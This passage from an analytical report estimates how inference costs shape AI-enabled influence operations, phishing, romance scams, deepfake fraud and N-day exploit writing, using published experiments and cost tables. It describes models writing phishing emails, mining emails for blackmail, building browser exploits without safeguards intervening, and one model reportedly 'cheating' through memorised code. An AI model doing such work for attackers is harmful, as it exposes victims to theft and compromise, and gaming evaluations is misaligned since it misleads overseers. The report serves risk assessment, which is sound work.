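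Inference is also a small part of the retail price of fake engagement. According to the Cambridge team, a 2022 study found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments or 90,000 fake views. A comment therefore cost roughly five cents, including the account and the posting. At $8 per million tokens, the 75 tokens in a short comment cost about 0.06 cents, so free inference would lower the price of a comment by little more than 1%.

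Operators can buy accounts, posts and views, but the attention of real people and a reputation they trust are much harder to buy. Two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, got both by working through institutions that looked independent. OpenAI rates such campaigns from 1 to 6 according to how far their content spreads beyond the operators' own accounts. None of the five operations it exposed in May 2024 rated higher than 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

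The Iranian operation is the more useful case for comparing volume with placement because it used ChatGPT for both articles and comments. Its operators polished long articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and pitched them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little engagement. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

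If each article was 1,500 tokens long, all 100 came to 150,000 tokens, or 3% of the Brexit botnet's output. The main constraint was finding editors willing to publish them. The model helped more by making the English good enough than by increasing the amount of text. Publication also did not guarantee readers. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

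The Russian operation ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated the operation 5, the highest rating it had given. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign material. In one episode, they claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, posing as the education authority, to tell them to hold events that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Johnson describes another episode, in which a fake audio clip about cutting off the water supply to La Paz led the Bolivian government to issue a denial.

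One email or one audio clip is closer to the few-answers pathway than to additive harm. The newspapers and officials who responded were the ones who spread it, so halving the operators' output would have made no difference if that email still went out. Bot Mutiny notes OpenAI's warning that the operators took credit for events they had no part in, so their own account of the impact is unreliable. A high rating also measures how far a story travelled, not whether anyone believed it.

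OpenAI reports that, among the 30 covert operations it exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. In June 2026, it found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity in the cases described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI can study only the operations that use its models and that it catches. This leaves out any that run an open-weight model on their own machines, and those might produce the most text.

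AI systems can now also make disinformation more credible. In October 2026 a fake video, probably made with AI and linked to Russia, falsely accused a candidate for the US Senate of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims to their users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The operators needed only one video for other companies' chatbots to present its claims as answers.

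### Whether persuasion makes volume matter again

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns change public opinion. Persuasion experiments test only whether a message or a conversation changes the mind of someone who pays attention to it. For example, the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues that Puri cites tested single messages, so it does not show how the effects of many messages add up.

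If each exposure to a message added the same small amount of persuasion, a thousand passing posts could do more than one good conversation. But persuasion may depend on holding someone's attention. A single direct argument could then achieve more than months of hints, and an operator would gain little by producing more hints. A large number of fake accounts could also persuade people by making an opinion look popular.

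Models can also argue with voters directly. Puri cites a 2025 study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was better at changing people's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour than humans who had an incentive to persuade. A campaign that wanted to argue with voters one at a time used to be limited by needing a trained person for every conversation, and a model removes that limit.

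The best argument that volume still matters is that each extra AI agent adds another apparently independent voice, and each extra conversation reaches another person. In 2016 bots mostly repeated other people's messages, but an AI agent can hold a conversation, remember it, and adjust its approach to the person. A group of agents can keep up separate personalities for months, test which messages spread, and agree with one another in public so that a fringe view seems widely held. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports a warning about unprecedented speed and scale from Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency. It also describes leaked documents suggesting that the Chinese company GoLaxy was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The University of Cambridge research cites a network of 1,140 accounts on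 X that used generative AI to run automated conversations.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) also provides some evidence from a working propaganda site with ties to Russia, comparing its output before and after it adopted AI tools. Afterward, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles as persuasive as the old ones. The study does not establish how many people the site reached or influenced.

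Running agents takes far more inference than generating posts, mainly because agents read so much. An agent that reads 200,000 tokens of other people's posts a day and writes 10,000 costs about 48 cents a day at the prices used above. Ten thousand such agents would cost $4,800 a day, or about $1.75 million a year. A state could pay this, but a small group might not be able to, so the cost of inference limits who can run a campaign with such agents and how large it gets.

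A conversation with ten model replies of 200 tokens each takes about 2,000 output tokens and 17,000 input tokens, because the model rereads its instructions and the whole exchange before each reply. That costs five cents, so a million conversations would cost $50,000. Finding a million people who will talk to a stranger about politics for ten turns is the harder part, and experiments don't measure that difficulty because their participants have already agreed to take part.

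Suppose that one person in 1,000 responds to an unexpected message and stays for the whole conversation. If each opening message costs one cent to write, as in the estimate that includes prompts and discarded drafts, the openings cost $10 per conversation, 200 times as much as the conversation itself. A million conversations would require a billion opening messages and cost about $10 million. An operator could avoid most of this expense by sending everyone the same opening message and using the model only when somebody answers, but platforms can filter identical messages far more easily than varied ones.

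In the introduction to their interview with two Clemson University researchers, Jackson and Hendrix write that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. The researchers followed invented stories about Ukraine's president, spread by a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516, through social media and into Google searches. Persuasion experiments would miss this effect, so an assessor would instead count how many people discuss or look up a story. A single story that catches on may matter more than thousands that do not. Producing many stories in the hope that one spreads is a repeated search, and the cost of inference matters only if drafting the failed stories costs more than getting them in front of an audience.

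## Estimating the inference in fraud

Fraud is easier to analyse than propaganda because fraudsters can count what they earn and soon abandon a scheme that costs more than it brings in, whereas a propagandist may never learn whether a campaign changed anyone's mind. To judge whether the price of inference limits fraud, an assessor has to compare it with the fraudster's other costs and likely revenue.

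### Why mass fraud is crude and targeted fraud is rare

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research worked out much of the economics before conversational language models existed. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) divided attacks into two types. A scalable attack, such as spam, costs almost the same however many people it reaches. A targeted attack takes work for each person, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost.

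Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. An attacker who spends an hour on each target, with that time valued at the US minimum wage, reaches 386 people for the same $2,800. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. The targeted attacker has to make up the difference with a higher success rate or richer victims.

Personalising the spam would not have helped much. Each email earned $0.000008 on average. Herley cites an experiment in which targeted phishing worked 4.5 times as often as generic phishing, which would have added $0.000028 per email. Tailoring would have lost money if it cost more than that per message. Mass fraud therefore stayed crude, and targeted attackers looked for the few people whose wealth was both large and visible. Everyone else was safe from targeted attacks mainly because the expected return was too small to justify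 an hour's work.

Targeted attackers also lose money on the wrong targets. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target viable if attacking that person would pay. If a share d of targets is viable, each viable target brings a net gain G, and each failed attempt costs C, then:

expected profit per target = d × G − (1 − d) × C

The result is positive only if d is greater than C / (G + C). If one target in 100 is viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

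This explains why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria, the question in Herley's title. Sending an email about a lost fortune there takes almost no effort, but every reply starts a long exchange that someone has to conduct by hand. An absurd story puts off sceptical readers, who would have wasted the scammer's time, and leaves the most gullible.

A model that can conduct the exchange lowers C, the cost of a failed attempt. If a failed attempt costs $100 in labour and a success nets $2,000, the scammer breaks even when one target in 21 is viable. If a failed attempt costs $1, one in 2,001 is enough. The scammer can then profitably pursue doubtful prospects and has less need of an absurd story to filter them out.

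### Tailored attacks on ordinary people

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to criminals who have already broken into a computer. Such criminals could do the same thing to every victim or study one valuable victim closely. Ransomware attackers take the first approach. They encrypt everyone's files and demand payment, although many victims have backups and might pay far more to keep a secret. Carlini's group argued that a language model could read each victim's files and choose the most profitable threat.

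Carlini and colleagues tested this on about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Without being told what to look for, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an employee who was having an affair with a colleague. Processing all the emails with this model would cost several thousand dollars, or at least $20 per employee. If that affair were the only secret a blackmailer could use, they would have to extort several thousand dollars to break even. The researchers accept that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but expect prices to keep falling. On the simpler task of finding passwords in the emails, GPT-4o mini did better than the original GPT-4 at about a hundredth of the price.

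In another test, they had a model operate a bank's website as if it had taken over a customer's session, and told it to send $500 to a given address. The model filled in the forms correctly, using about a million input tokens at a cost of $3. But the bank asks customers to confirm payments to new recipients by a second method, so a real thief would have got no money this way. The model made the stolen access cheap to use but didn't make it easier to get the money out.

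### What the phishing experiments measured

Spear-phishing, in which the attacker tailors a deceptive message to its recipient, is the best-tested case of cheap tailoring. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for information on a person and wrote them an email. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups.

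| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| The same, with a human check | 56% |

Researching and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes per target, while the tool did it for about four cents. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment was too small to detect modest differences between the three better methods. The comparison with human experts understates what an expert can do, because the experts wrote a single email for their whole group.

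Heiding and colleagues then estimated profits. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to one, with a middle estimate of 2.35%. These percentages come from legitimate marketing, because no credible figures existed for phishing. If the attacker's time is worth the average US wage, the experts' emails break even only when about 23% of clicks lead to a payment. The automated emails, which take a minute of human time each, break even at less than 1%. Nearly all the difference comes from saved labour. The estimate leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, so it overstates the profits of both methods.

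A much larger experiment found lower click rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Their system started with only an email address and used self-hosted models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, running on a single data-centre chip. About 10% of recipients clicked on the automated spear-phishing emails, compared with about 4% for generic ones and 24% for 100 emails tailored by hand. The university's commercial filters flagged one of 3,949 emails.

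If such a chip rents for $2 an hour, as Czybik's group assumed, the automated emails cost about $0.03 each, or about $0.30 per click. The handwritten emails took nearly 12 hours and produced 24 clicks, so each click took about half an hour of work. That work would cost $2.73 at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, which Heiding's group used for attackers abroad. People still wrote better emails, but a model produced clicks at about a ninth of the cost.

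Tailoring emails pays if an extra click is worth more than it costs. A hundred tailored emails cost $3 and bring about six more clicks than a hundred generic ones, so each extra click costs about 50 cents. Under the Heiding group's assumptions, a click is worth $3.20 at the middle conversion rate and 82 cents at the lowest, so tailoring pays at both rates. It would not have paid in the spam campaign Herley discusses, because three cents per email is about a thousand times what that spammer could have afforded to add.

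More personal information does not always help the attacker. Czybik's group found that people with the most information online were the least likely to click, apparently because the models wrote vaguer emails when given more detailed profiles. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 US workers to judge AI-written phishing emails that used up to four levels of detail about their jobs. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%, but details that were wrong or did not suit the workplace made them suspicious. An attacker who already has a company's internal directory may therefore gain more from a model than one who has only a search engine.

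Click rates also vary too much for an assessor to apply one population's rate to another. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, of whom 12 (11%) clicked at least once. The rate per email was 4.5%, and the study had no human-written emails for comparison. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. In its statement *AI Goes Phishing*, BIFOLD, the institute behind the university experiment, argues that real rates could be higher than the experiment's 10% because the recipients had received security training and the models were simple.

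### An AI partner in a romance scam

Unlike phishing, which usually takes one click, a romance-baiting scam takes weeks of conversation. The scammer befriends or courts a stranger online, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run these scams from guarded compounds, often with trafficked workers.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. In one division of about 300 people, 87% made first contact with victims or built their trust. These jobs consist mostly of scripted text, which a model could take over. Senior staff handled the last stage, when the victim pays, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft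 messages. None reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end.

To test whether a model could do the trust-building, Gressel's group had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, one human and one AI. The volunteers believed both were human. The AI partner sent short messages with occasional typos, waited before replying and wrote first after long silences. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) agreed when the AI asked, and four (18%) agreed when the human asked. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

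The result is striking but comes from only six people. The two partners recommended different apps, and some volunteers may simply have preferred a productivity app to a puzzle. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have done better. On the other hand, the volunteers were probably more used to digital technology than typical victims are.

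Ethical limits shaped all of these experiments. Researchers cannot take people's savings, court them for months or impersonate their real colleagues without risking serious harm. For this reason, Francia and colleagues used a survey in which everyone knew the emails were fake. Gressel and colleagues kept the conversations platonic and required volunteers to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so they could not measure how many strangers would reply or stay interested. Nobody in any of the experiments lost money. The experiments therefore provide fairly good evidence on whether a model can win a click or some trust, but almost none on how often either leads to a payment, and the profit estimates are most sensitive to that rate.

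### Pricing an eight-week conversation

The study gives enough detail to roughly estimate the inference in a full romance scam. If the conversation lasts eight weeks with 40 messages a day, half of them from the scammer, the model writes 1,120 messages. At 20 words each, which was typical of the AI partner, they come to about 30,000 tokens.

As with the fake accounts, input costs more than output. Before each reply, the model has to process its persona and instructions, summaries of earlier days and the latest messages, which might total 6,000 tokens. Suppose it also generates 500 tokens of hidden reasoning per reply, and separate requests for summaries and check-ins double the bill. At the prices used for the botnet, $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, the conversation costs about $36.

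| Part of the conversation | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the victim | 30,000 | $0.24 |
| Hidden reasoning | 560,000 | $4.48 |
| Reading before each reply | 6.7 million | $13.44 |
| Summaries and check-ins | Same again | $18.16 |
| Total | About 14.6 million | $36.32 |

A person who spends one minute on each message needs almost 19 hours for the same conversation, which costs $102 at the Russian wage and $645 at the US wage. Many workers in the compounds are paid far less than either wage. One worker can keep up about 30 such conversations in a ten-hour day, and the model would cost about $19 a day for the same 30. If a criminal group can house, feed and guard a worker for less than $19 a day, forced labour is cheaper. This fits what insiders told Gressel's group, that cost was the main barrier to full automation because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model.

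The possible takings are much larger than either cost. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI received about 453,000 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud for that year, with losses of more than $17.7 billion, or about $39,000 per complaint. A few very large losses raise this average, and people who lose little may not report it, but romance-baiting victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $39,000 per victim, the group would recover the cost of the model's conversations if about one in 1,070 succeeded, and the cost of the Russian-wage worker's if about one in 380 did. It would need a higher success rate in both cases to cover its other costs.

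The price of inference therefore has little effect on scams against wealthy victims. Even at ten times the price, a $363 conversation would break even if one in 107 succeeded. The price matters more when targets have less to lose. If a target has a one in 20 chance of losing $1,000, the scammer can expect $50, which covers the $36 cost of using a model but not the $102 cost of using a worker. Scammers now drop people with little money early to save labour, but they might not if a model were cheap enough.

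If inference is expensive, a group that already has workers can also go back to having them write the messages. Limits on inference would then remove only the extra fraud that a model made possible, and could prolong the demand for forced labour. This effect is weaker than the formula for additive harm suggests, because halving a scammer's access to a model halves the harm only if nobody else writes the missing messages. Criminals could also avoid paying a model provider, since Puri found that a spear-phishing campaign could run on consumer-grade hardware.

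### Contacts, accounts and cashing out

A scammer with unlimited free text still has to reach people. University staff are easy to find because their addresses are public, but romance scammers need strangers to answer unexpected messages, and they need believable accounts to send them from. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that profiles on dating sites and social media were often set up with identity documents bought for $70 to $100 each. A profile costs two or three times as much as generating the model's messages in an eight-week conversation, though a scammer can use it for many victims until the platform closes it. Bulk emailers also have to replace domains, because spam filters block those that send too much. Heiding's group estimated that this adds about a cent per email, a third of what Czybik's group estimated for the whole personalised message.

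Thieves usually find it harder to keep stolen money than to get passwords. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, who receive a stolen payment in their own account and send it on in a form that the bank cannot recall. A mule is useful only once or twice before the payments start to bounce, so a group with 50 mules can empty at most about 100 bank accounts, however many passwords it phishes. Stolen bank logins sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, which Herley took as a sign that passwords were plentiful and mules were scarce.

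Cryptocurrency has loosened this constraint, because payments don't pass through a bank that could reverse them. It accounted for more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). A group paid this way must still launder the proceeds, and in romance-baiting it also needs senior staff to close the deal. If a model multiplied the number of trusting victims by ten, the group could then be limited by how many senior staff it had, at least until it trained more of them or trusted a model with their work.

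### One convincing call

Some frauds need very little AI output. In early 2024, Hong Kong police reported that an employee of a multinational company, later identified as the engineering firm Arup, had paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. That is about as much as was lost in 640 average cases of cyber-enabled fraud combined, based on the FBI's figures.

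At 150 words a minute, the script for a half-hour call like this is 4,500 words, or 6,000 tokens, which cost about five cents to generate. Video takes far more computing than text, but even a $10,000 bill for video would be 0.04% of the amount stolen. The fraud depends on whether the imitation is good enough to fool one employee for the length of the call. The criminals also have to find someone with authority to make large payments, obtain recordings of the right executives and have accounts ready to receive the money.

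A fraud that uses one AI-generated video call to steal millions belongs with the few-answers pathways. Making video generation ten times as expensive would not deter a group that expected to steal that much, and a limit on how much video each user could make would have to be extremely tight to prevent one call. The same tools can also support additive harm. A criminal who clones the voices of thousands of grandchildren to ask their grandparents for bail money needs a separate recording, script and phone call for each family.

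### What the loss figures can and cannot show

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime for 2025, up from 859,532 the year before, with total losses of nearly $21 billion. For the first time, it also counted complaints that mentioned AI, and found 22,364 with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The FBI published these figures in April 2026, so comparable totals for 2026 will probably not appear until spring 2027.

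Many victims never file a complaint. beSpacific reports an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, that Americans actually lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share is still 4%. The estimate gives some indication of how much fraud goes unreported, but adds little independent evidence about AI's share of it.

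That share depends on what victims notice. A victim may realise afterwards that a voice was cloned, but is unlikely to know that a model translated a scammer's messages. In the romance-scam experiment, a few volunteers suspected that their partner was an AI, and nearly all of them talked themselves out of it. Most identified the right partner only after the researchers revealed that one was a machine. The FBI's count will therefore miss many cases, and probably more as models improve.

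Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI would not measure the harm AI caused, because some victims would have lost the same money without it. The average loss in the AI complaints was about $40,000, almost the same as in cyber-enabled fraud as a whole. This could mean that AI adds little to the loss per victim, or that many of the other cases also involved AI. Changes in total reported losses are also hard to interpret, because the total can rise when scammers send more messages, succeed more often or find richer victims, but also when more victims report the fraud.

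If every scam compound uses ChatGPT as routinely as the 34 interviewed insiders described, AI is involved in almost all romance-baiting losses. But the compounds were already making large profits with human labour, so removing AI might prevent only a small part of those losses. To estimate that part, researchers would need to compare similar scam operations before and after they adopted a model, using records of how many people they contacted, how many paid and how much.

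## Estimating the inference in exploit writing

A romance scammer who uses a model pays for a new conversation with every victim, but an attacker can spend days of computing on one exploit and then use it against thousands of people at almost no extra cost. To judge whether the price of inference limits such attackers, an assessor has to estimate how much the first working exploit costs and how long it stays useful.

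### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do things its developers never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit because an attacker can only use them to crash the program. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe how an attacker gets from a vulnerability to an exploit. The attacker turns the mistake into small building blocks, such as a way to read memory that should be off limits, and then combines them into a complete attack.

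Modern software has several layers of protection, so an attacker often needs more than one vulnerability. A browser, for example, opens web pages inside a sandbox that keeps them away from the user's files. Someone who wants to take over Firefox needs at least one vulnerability to run code inside the sandbox and another to escape it, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*. An exploit chain joins the exploits for all the layers, and fails if any of them is missing.

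A patch fixes a vulnerability but also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Firefox is open source, so a fix can appear in its public code days or weeks before the release that contains it, and some users then delay installing the release. Security researchers call a vulnerability an N-day once it is public, in contrast to a zero-day.

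The patch gap used to be less dangerous because writing an exploit took so long. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

Writing an exploit is a repeated search, as in the laboratory stage of the PaperCut campaign. A successful exploit works against everyone who has not yet installed the patch.

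### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether an open-weight model could do this work alone. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) summarise it in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*. Epoch tested GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had released in August, and wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources.

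For each version of Firefox, Epoch gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Epoch told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, and gave no further help. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which of them concerned security and which flaws to combine.

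The aim was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could have used such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in.

The model needed a lot of trial and error. In one attempt, it found a fix for a memory error and worked out how to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from reaching the file. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that did not work and added more stages until the page did what Epoch had asked. No provider's safeguards intervened, although Epoch had presented the task as a security exercise.

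The six successes are not independent, because every attack on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished vulnerability. KIberblick reports that the model found this same flaw in each attempt. Epoch told Mozilla about it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The cost of about $1,000 per version therefore comes from a period when one reusable part of the chain was available, and the next chain may cost more.

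The model may also have benefited from already knowing the code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in which the company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. GLM-5.3 was probably trained too early to have seen the fixes in Epoch's test, but it may well have seen much of the rest of Firefox's code. This makes the Firefox result a poor guide to software whose code has never been public, but no less realistic for open-source programs, against which an attacker has the same advantage.

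### Which cost applies to which attacker

Epoch's experiment produced several figures, and people can easily quote the wrong one.

| Figure | What it measures | When an assessor should use it |
|---|---|---|
| About $1,000 | Compute to attack one more version, once the set-up works | For a group that already has a working set-up or can copy one |
| Over $100,000 | All compute Epoch spent on Firefox, including building a test environment and preliminary tests | As a rough guide for someone starting from nothing |
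| 12 hours | The fastest success | For deciding how quickly a developer must ship a fix |
| 48 hours | The time limit for each attempt | As the longest a successful attempt could have taken |
| About $100,000 | Compute spent on Chrome without a comparable success | As weak evidence that Chrome was harder for this model and set-up |

The first two amounts fit together in a simple formula. If setting up costs S, each further attack costs m and the attacker makes n of them, then:

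cost per exploit = S / n + m

The six successful attacks account for about $6,000 of Epoch's spending on Firefox, which leaves at least $94,000 for everything else. An attacker with the same costs would pay $95,000 for one exploit, about $16,700 each for six, or $2,880 each for 50. Real attackers could pay less, because they could skip experiments that only a researcher needs, or more, because Epoch's total covers payments for the model but not the wages of the people who built the set-up. If somebody publishes a working set-up, S falls almost to zero for everyone else.

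An assessor should also check whether a quoted cost includes failed attempts. If one attempt cost $1,000 and half of all attempts failed, each success would cost $2,000 on average.

The Chrome result is harder to turn into a cost per success. Suppose Epoch had spent all $100,000 on 100 independent attempts at $1,000 each. If each had a 3% chance of working, all 100 would fail only about 5% of the time, so the cost per success would probably be above $33,000. But some of the money presumably went on setup, which would mean there were fewer real attempts and weaken the conclusion. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded.

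Anthropic had already reported a much lower figure for Chrome. According to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu…* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that a lighter version of GLM-5.3 had built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, about one five-thousandth of what Epoch spent without success. Both results could be right if the tests started from different points, because building an attack on a known flaw costs far less than searching for flaws in the current version. Neither figure is much use to an assessor who doesn't know what the model was given at the start.

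### Costs across many patches and contracts

Anthropic's N-day study, published in June 2026, covers more vulnerabilities than Epoch's experiment and counts the failures. Anthropic's strongest model at the time was Claude Mythos Preview.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues first gave six models 18 recent patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. To prove it had found the bug that the patch fixed, each model had to produce an input that crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one. Mythos Preview succeeded on 14. It then turned eight of the crashes into working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced two exploits.

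These exploits ran against the JavaScript component alone. In a real browser, the attacker would also have to escape the sandbox, so the study measures only part of the chain that GLM-5.3 completed for Epoch.

Windows was a harder test in one respect, because Microsoft does not publish its source code and the models had to work from the compiled program. Mythos Preview caused a crash for 18 of 21 patches, at a cost of about $2,200. For eight patches it built full chains that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, while Opus 4.8 built none. The full chains cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 per success.

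The study also compared its results with forecasts from Microsoft, which had rated exploitation of 14 of the flaws as unlikely or less likely. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of those 14 and built a full chain for one. A company that delays patching flaws with low ratings may be relying on an estimate of what human experts would find worth their time.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured cost per success more directly in December 2025. They studied smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. An exploit for a smart contract can transfer the money straight to the attacker, so its dollar value is easy to measure. They worked only on simulated copies of the blockchains.

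They ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently created contracts with no known vulnerabilities. It found two that it could exploit. The whole search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and the search formula gives:

cost per success = $1.22 / (2 / 2,849) ≈ $1,738

The average exploit brought in $1,847 in simulated money, leaving a profit of $109. This margin is very uncertain because there were only two successes. One fewer would have doubled the cost per success to $3,476, and two more would have halved it to $869. An attacker could also lower this cost by choosing contracts better, because almost all the money was spent on contracts where the model found nothing. The tokens needed for a successful exploit had fallen by 70% over four generations of Claude models, so the estimate was already becoming outdated when it was published.

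The flaws were real. Four days after the model found one of them, an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

| Test | Successes | Compute cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 on Firefox, set-up excluded | 6 of 6 versions | About $6,000 | About $1,000 |
| Mythos Preview on Windows | 8 of 21 patches | $15,700 | About $2,000 |
| GPT-5 on smart contracts | 2 of 2,849 contracts | $3,476 | $1,738 |

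The similar totals are largely a coincidence. On smart contracts, each try was cheap and almost all failed, while a single success against Firefox took many hours of work. An attacker with only $100 to spend could examine about 80 contracts, with roughly a 6% chance of success, but could not finish a typical attack on Firefox.

### What a larger token budget buys

An attacker can spend extra tokens on longer attempts or on more attempts. Every attempt in the N-day study had the same limit of three million tokens, so the study did not directly compare limits. The timing of the successes still gives some idea of what a smaller limit would have prevented.

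On the easier task of causing a crash in Firefox's JavaScript component, Mythos Preview had its first success after about 12 minutes and 13 successes within 40 minutes. More time helped little after that, as the fourteenth success took until about the three-hour mark and the last four never came. Full exploits came much more slowly. An attacker would have had one after an hour and eight after 12 hours.

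The researchers also repeated the crash test 50 times for each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded all 50 times on seven of the 18 flaws, so paying for a second attempt at any of those would have gained nothing. Opus 4.8 did so on only one. Repeated attempts therefore help a less reliable model more. Xiao, Killian and colleagues saw the same pattern in smart contracts, where the benefit of extra runs shrank over a year as models got better at finding the right approach the first time.

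Repeated attempts do not make up for a large gap in ability. Opus 4.8 had three attempts at each of the 21 Windows patches and failed all 63. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 63 failures would occur only about 4% of the time. Its true success rate was probably below 5%, though perhaps not zero, since several attempts came close.

The search formula treats attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success. But within a long attempt, the agent learns from its crashes and builds on partial results, so its chance of success rises as it goes on. Cutting Epoch's limit from 48 hours to 24 would not have affected the 12-hour success, but a six-hour limit would have prevented it unless the attacker could save the work and continue in a new session.

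Calling exploit writing a "single-query" harm is therefore misleading. In the N-day study, a crash and the exploit built from it could take up to six million tokens, more than the 4.9 million in all the Brexit botnet's posts. At the $8 per million output tokens used to price the botnet, the $1,000 for one Firefox attack would buy 125 million tokens, enough for the posts of about 25 such botnets. An assessor who expects a short exchange will underestimate both the cost and the length of the record a provider could examine.

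Treating a large token bill as a barrier to harm is the opposite error, because an attacker pays it once and can then reuse the exploit. Spread over 10,000 victims, even the $95,000 cost of starting from nothing is $9.50 each. Having to raise the money up front excludes some attackers but does little to limit the harm done by the rest.

### What attackers' own logs show

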